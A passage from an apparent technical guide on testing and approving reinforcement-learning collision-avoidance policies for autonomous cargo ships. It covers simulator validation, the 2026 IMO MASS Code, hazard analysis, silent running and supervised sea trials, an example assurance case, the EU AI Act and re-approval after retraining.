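AIS data doesn't include rudder angles or engine orders, so it can't be used to check whether a simulated ship responds correctly to a command. To check this, the team has to record commands and movements on the real vessel, fit the model to some of the manoeuvres and compare its predictions for the rest with the recorded movements. The test manoeuvres should include the kind of turn the policy will make in an emergency, because a model that accurately predicts gentle course changes at full speed may be wrong about a hard turn at 5 knots.

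Scale models offer a step between simulation and sea trials. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a simulator paired with a model vessel in a test basin. One team used the vessel to check an automatic docking controller. Another used the simulator for a monitor that calculates bounds on the robustness value, allowing for errors in the model of the ship's motion. If the lower bound is positive, the ship should meet the rule despite errors of the assumed size. Basin tests can reveal faults in the control software and its timing, but tests on a small hull with no traffic around it provide weak evidence about encounters between full-size ships.

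The simulated target ships also need checking. A team can use AIS tracks from similar encounters to check whether they turn as early and as sharply as real ships. If real ships usually give way at three miles and the simulated ones at one, the test contains too many close encounters and too few of the early turns that a policy must learn to account for when its ship is the stand-on vessel.

Even a well-checked simulator covers only the encounters run in it. Glomsrud et al. (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, argue that assurance also requires formal evidence, and they use simulation to check whether parts of an autonomous ferry meet written specifications. The simulated encounters with the smallest margins are a good place to start sea trials, using virtual target ships, because a small error in the simulator would change their outcomes first.

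## Sea trials, the safety argument and approval

Even after good results in simulation, a ship needs permission to sail from its flag state, the country where the owner has registered it. The flag state often lets a classification society carry out the surveys. Since 1 July 2026, flag states have had an international text to work from, the MASS Code, which is printed in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

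### Which ships the MASS Code covers

The IMO adopted the Code in May 2026 as a voluntary instrument, so its provisions use "should" throughout. It is goal-based, meaning it describes what a system should achieve and leaves the technology open. For collision avoidance, the goal is to provide a means of following the COLREGs. Decisions should be timely, stay within the ship's safe operating limits and not create another intolerable risk. The Code gives no distance, time or success rate for these provisions.

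The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Nobody knows how often crewed ships collide per encounter, so an applicant can't simply compare its system's collision rate with theirs. Under the Code, the applicant and the flag state must agree on the evaluation criteria.

The IMO's MASS Code applies to cargo ships covered by the main safety convention, SOLAS, which in practice means 500 gross tonnage and above. Governments may apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft, government ships on non-commercial service and passenger ships. The IMO has deferred the question of passenger ships, according to Morgan (2026) in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*. Almost every vessel that has run a learned policy on the water, from 5-kilogram models to Cui and colleagues' 17-ton boat, is therefore too small for the Code's main scope.

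Morgan also writes that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy:

1. Crew on board, with automated decision support.
2. Remote control, with crew on board.
3. Remote control, with no crew on board.
4. Full autonomy.

These degrees come from the IMO's review of existing rules, which began in 2018, but the adopted text instead uses "modes of operation", which can differ for each function and each part of a voyage. A ship's record could show that a policy steers on the open sea under an officer's supervision and that the officer steers in port. Separate modes suit a learned policy better than one degree for the whole ship, because the evidence for the policy usually covers only some kinds of water.

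Every ship under the Code has one human master at a time, who keeps overall responsibility in every mode and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore only if nobody is on board. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over. The Code doesn't set a figure for this, and the masters' estimates, which run up to ten minutes, depend heavily on where the person is.

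Approval by the flag state doesn't settle whether an autonomous ship may enter other countries' waters. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* discusses a draft resolution that urged coastal states to let these ships enter. The adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate the ships' safe operation if they are satisfied that the ship complies with the Code and with any additional measures needed in their jurisdiction.

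### Hazards without a broken part

The Code's approval process has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. A risk assessment starts in the first step and becomes more detailed in the second. It should cover random failures, such as a burnt-out sensor, and "systemic failures", which can arise from unforeseen interactions between parts.

This matters for a learned policy, which can steer into another ship while every component works as designed. A method that asks only which part might break will miss that. One of the methods the Code refers to, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the orders that a controller can give and looks for circumstances in which each would be dangerous. For an order to turn to starboard, the analysis might begin like this:

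| How the order can be unsafe | Example | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't give it | A false position makes a collision course look like a safe pass | Shift own ship's reported position by a mile |
| The policy gives it when it shouldn't | Own ship is the stand-on vessel and the other ship is already giving way | Encounters with correct and late give-way turns |
| It comes too late | The other ship's officer has already started to act | Compare the distance at the turn with recorded traffic |
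| It ends too soon | The ship returns to its route before the other ship is past | Check clearance until the ships are moving apart |

For each hazard, the team then looks for a measure that prevents the accident. Under the Code, designers should provide independent layers of protection, in proportion to the risk, and consider events that affect several systems at once. Satellite interference is such an event, so safeguards that rely on the same satellite receiver count as one layer.

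### Writing down where the policy may steer

The Code separates the limits of the whole ship from those of each system on it. The ship's limits form the operational envelope. A single system, such as the one that avoids collisions, has its own operational design domain, the conditions in which it works as intended. For a policy trained with one target ship, the domain might look like this:

- **Place:** open coastal water, outside traffic lanes and port approaches, at least three miles from any shoal.
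- **Traffic:** no more than one other vessel within six nautical miles.
- **Weather:** daylight, visibility of at least five miles, and wind and waves no stronger than in the sea trials.
- **Ship:** a speed of 8 to 12 knots, a loading within the tested range, and working radar, steering and engine.

If a second vessel appears, the policy has left its domain, but the ship may still be inside its envelope because an officer on the bridge can take over. The Code calls this a degraded state. If nobody can take over and the ship can't continue within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state. The designer has to define that state beforehand, assess its risks and show by testing that it works. Depending on the risk, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. If the fallback fails, the crew or remote operators follow a contingency plan.

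An autonomous system should also be able to tell whether it is inside its domain. Speed is easy to measure and wind is fairly easy. Traffic is harder, because the count leaves out any boat without AIS that the radar misses. A limit belongs in the domain only if the ship can measure it. Otherwise a person has to check it, and the approval should name that person.

### From the test bench to regular service

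Before full-scale tests, the applicant agrees on a verification and validation plan with the flag state. Under the Code, this plan covers, among other things, wrong and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states. Simulation can support the tests at sea but should not replace them. The Code doesn't prescribe the stages in between, so those described below are one option.

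| Stage | What opens it | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tests | A hazard analysis, written limits, and simulation results for this exact version | Late or different outputs; an override that fails |
| Silent running | Stable operation on the ship's own computer | Dangerous advice; vessels that the sensors missed |
| Supervised trials | No unexplained dangerous advice; a tested override; permission for the trial area | A takeover that was really needed; a ship that moves differently from the model |
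| Service within narrow limits | Completed full-scale tests, final approval and a survey | A near miss; leaving the limits without an alarm |
| Wider service | Records from the narrow limits, plus new tests for each added condition | Any of the above |

For the hardware tests, engineers connect the ship's real control computer to a simulated ship. They compare the computer's outputs with those from the original simulation, because compressing a network to fit a smaller computer can change them. They also delay messages, disconnect sensors and measure how long the override takes to move the rudder. Under the Code, the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it replaces. Measuring the signals that reach the motors at this stage would also reveal a hidden limit like the one on Batista and colleagues' catamaran.

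### Running silently beside an officer

In silent running, the policy receives live sensor data and records what it would do, while an officer steers as usual. This adds no new danger to the ship, and the data contains the clutter, gaps and odd behaviour that simulators leave out. If the ship has ten encounters a day in which it must give way or stand on, the policy would record its choice in 600 encounters over 60 days.

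Many of the policy's recommendations will differ from what the officer did, but a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Experienced navigators can compare the two manoeuvres without knowing which came from the policy. If they find none of the 600 recommendations dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or about 18 dangerous recommendations a year.

Another weakness of silent running is that the officer's actions determine the policy's next inputs. If the officer turns at four miles, the policy is never tested on the encounter it would have faced at one mile, so the trial rarely includes the most dangerous situations. When the policy and the officer choose different actions, the team can continue the encounter in a simulator from that moment with the policy steering, but the test then depends on simulated traffic again.

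During silent running, a policy with memory also relies on a record of recent movements produced by the officer's steering, whereas in training its own steering produced that record. This difference alone may lead it to give poor advice, or good advice that it couldn't have reached by itself. Silent running is therefore a strong test of the sensors but a weaker test of the policy.

### Letting the policy steer

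The Code allows a flag state to issue a provisional certificate for full-scale tests. The applicant must first test the individual systems, and the authority must accept any simulation results and the updated design documents. The certificate covers a stated area and period. During the tests, the ship should have extra protection that the final design may lack, such as an officer at the controls of a ship intended to sail without one.

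Teams can start with virtual target ships, as Cui and colleagues did with virtual obstacles, and then use a real target boat whose crew knows the plan. Tests in ordinary traffic come last, because the crews of other vessels haven't agreed to take part.

The officer needs a fixed distance from an obstacle at which to take over. The small cargo vessel in the earlier example needs 150 metres to turn clear. If the officer needs 20 seconds to take control, the vessel covers another 103 metres at 10 knots. The officer must therefore start taking over at least 253 metres away, or 212 metres at 6 knots, plus a margin for errors in the measured distance. If the trial basin is too small to allow this distance, the result depends more on the officer's reflexes than on the policy.

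After each takeover, the team should replay the situation in the simulator without the officer's intervention. If the ship would have stayed clear, the officer's warning display may need work, but if it would have collided, the system goes back for repair. Retraining the system produces a new policy, which should start again with the simulation tests instead of resuming the sea trial where the old policy stopped.

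### Accidents in trials of uncrewed vessels

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. One boat stalled off California, and another hit its side and went over its deck. In another test a few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with the matter blamed software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Reuters did not attribute either accident to a learned policy.

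Both accidents are reasons to test the connections between systems before the boats operate in the same water. Stopping isn't always a safe fallback, because in the collision the stalled boat became an obstacle for the next one. Support crews need a way to disable propulsion before they attach a tow line.

The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, an uncrewed research trimaran, abandoned its first Atlantic crossing in 2021 after a mechanical fault. In 2022 it reached North America, but only after further technical faults and a stop in the Azores. An engineer aboard might have repaired some of these faults at sea. Such a voyage is a weak test of the navigation software if the ship spends most of its time far from other traffic.

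Among the documented failures, learning was the likely cause only in the experimental ones described earlier, such as those of Cui and colleagues' weakened policies. These accidents and failures are too few to compare learned systems with conventional ones. Companies and navies have little reason to publish near misses, so the true number is probably higher.

### An assurance case for open coastal water

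By this point the team has simulation results, proofs, trial records and training certificates, and the flag state needs to know what they together show about safety. An assurance case sets this out by making a claim about safety, explaining why certain smaller claims would establish it, and giving evidence for each smaller claim.

The example here is a cargo ship with a learned collision-avoidance policy and a mask of the kind Krasowski and Althoff developed, operating within the limits listed above. The main claim is that, *on open coastal water within those limits, the system keeps the ship at least as safe from collision as the watch keeps a conventional ship*. The argument is that a collision would require an undetected vessel, a wrong manoeuvre, a ship that doesn't respond as predicted, a failed handover or the wrong software. Each row of the table deals with one of these causes.

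| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect every vessel early enough | Trials with small boats without AIS in the roughest permitted sea | Boats that reflect radar poorly |
| The mask permits only manoeuvres that follow the rules | A proof, and a review of its thresholds by navigators | The proof assumes one target ship and exact positions |
| The ship turns as the mask predicts | Turning trials when light and fully loaded | Fouling or damage since the trials |
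| An officer takes over in time when the ship leaves its limits | Unannounced drills on ordinary watches | Long quiet periods may slow the response |
| The ship carries the version that was tested | A digital fingerprint of the software, checked at every start | Little |

Detection is the weakest part of the safety argument. Suppose a fishing boat without AIS is crossing at right angles, both vessels are making 10 knots, and the radar first detects the boat one mile away. They would collide in about 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The mask takes 60 seconds to confirm that the encounter persists, and its emergency check covers the next three minutes, which leaves at most 15 seconds for the normal give-way manoeuvre. Detection at three miles would leave almost nine minutes.

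A missed boat also undermines several other claims. If the ship is already avoiding a tanker, the proof no longer applies, because there are two targets. The officer gets no alarm, because the system counts only one vessel, which is within its limits. More simulated encounters won't help if the simulator always gives the policy the boat's position. Repeated detection trials with the kinds of boat used on that coast would provide better evidence, and a human lookout would add a layer of protection that doesn't depend on the radar.

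Even if all five smaller claims hold, the comparison with a conventional ship remains uncertain. The flag state might accept a substitute for that comparison, such as clearances at least as large as those crews keep in recorded encounters. The assurance case should state this uncertainty so that the flag state knows it is accepting a judgement.

Critics of assurance cases can point to the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review in 2009 found the case full of errors and concluded that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A team can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project try to disprove each claim. The team should also write down in advance what result would make it withdraw the case.

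### What is special about a learned component

The Code's text contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning", although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) presents it as a framework for "AI-enabled" ships. The Code is technology-neutral, so the same provisions apply to a learned policy and a velocity-obstacle planner. None of them deals specifically with rewards, training scenarios or differences between training runs.

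Several of its software principles are still relevant to reinforcement learning. Software should have a well-defined domain, perform consistently, avoid unintended bias and be tested throughout its life. It should also be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes, which, read strictly, might exclude any neural network whose individual choices nobody can explain. But the same provision also describes what the relevant people should understand, including the development process, the data sources and the design procedures. A complete record of how the team trained and tested the policy comes closer to providing that understanding than an explanation generated after each turn.

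The Code also recommends logging enough data to reconstruct automated decisions and keeping it for at least 30 days. A policy's log should contain the exact inputs, the memory state, the software version and any correction made by a safeguard. Without the memory state, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the decision.

More detailed methods exist outside the Code. The University of York's AMLAS method sets out six stages for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It was designed for supervised learning, where a team can inspect a fixed set of labelled examples before training starts. A reinforcement-learning policy creates its own data by acting in a simulator, and the data changes as the policy improves. Evidence about the data therefore has to cover the simulator, the reward and the choice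 of training encounters.

A 2025 adaptation called AMLAS-RL addresses this with an iterative process for reinforcement learning. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. This is a useful template for ships, but it doesn't cover traffic rules or a vessel that takes half a minute to respond.

Classification societies have begun to fill the same gap. Morgan expects them to find assessing AI and software much harder than their traditional surveys. DNV published a recommended practice for assuring AI-enabled systems in 2023 and introduced class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2025. The notations distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. For software in general, the Code refers to UR E22, a requirement for computer-based systems shared by the major societies. These documents can provide a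 structure for approval, but the applicant still has to supply convincing evidence about the policy.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act affects marine equipment mostly indirectly. In the text adopted in 2024, Annex I lists the Marine Equipment Directive in Section B, together with laws on aircraft, cars and railways. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems in these products from most of the Act. The rule that classifies them, the articles that amend the separate product laws and a review clause still apply, as does the provision on regulatory test environments under certain conditions.

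Article 105 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment with an AI safety component. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer of approved marine equipment would therefore meet them through future marine standards rather than by following the Act's high-risk chapter directly.

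A policy may also fall outside the Marine Equipment Directive, which covers only listed types of equipment. The EU AI Act's other list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes safety components for managing road traffic but doesn't mention shipping. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What an update does to the approval

A flag state approves a particular system under particular assumptions. Under the Code, a ship needs an additional survey after a major modification to its autonomous functions, such as a software update that may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. The owner should also re-evaluate the description of the ship's operations whenever the software changes. If that description changes, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the authority may decide how much work this needs.

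Retraining fits these examples poorly. A new set of weights can have the same input and output formats and file size as the old one, run without a fault and still turn the ship the wrong way in a crossing. An owner might argue that retraining does not affect compatibility, security or stability. But the Code's list is only illustrative, so a flag state can still treat retraining as a major modification. It should, because the co-simulation study described earlier suggests that retraining can make a policy worse at something it used to do well.

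The owner and the authority can avoid arguing over each update by agreeing beforehand what to repeat:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Display text or layout | Tests with operators, if it affects what they notice |
| Same network, new or smaller computer | Hardware tests, with a comparison of outputs and timing |
| New sensor, same network | Detection trials, silent running and tests with faulty data |
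| Retrained network | All simulation tests, a new search for failures, silent running and a short supervised trial |
| Wider limits | Risk assessment, assurance case and trials in the added conditions |

A policy that keeps learning at sea would in effect need a new approval after every update. The Code's provisions on surveys and lifelong testing make little sense if the software changes between inspections, although a supplier might defend such learning by citing the Code's recommendation that systems be able to adapt to changing environments. Fixed weights, with a record of every version, are much easier to approve.

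Owners of large fleets should also install an update on one ship first, so that any mistake in it doesn't reach the whole fleet at once. Each ship needs the previous approved version on board, and before the ship enters heavy traffic, the crew should know how to restore that version.

### The route to a mandatory code

The voluntary Code begins what the IMO calls an experience-building phase, in which governments collect data on how the Code works in practice. Shipping Australia compares this phase to a stress test and warns against treating it as passive reporting. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version is due to start in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. A new chapter of SOLAS would make that version binding.

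The committee's next session, MSC 112, was scheduled for December 2026 and was to set up a working group on the framework for the experience-building phase. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief tells shipping nations to deliver on global emissions deal* (2026) reports that the IMO's environment committee began meeting on 30 November; MSC 112 had not met by then. Anyone preparing an application should check what MSC 112 decided about the data ships must report.

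Accident counts would reveal little about learned policies for years, because few ships will use them and collisions are rare. Reports would be more useful if they included the number of encounters in which a duty applied, every takeover and its cause, and the software version in use. Without the version, the IMO could end up averaging the records of different policies that steered the same ship.
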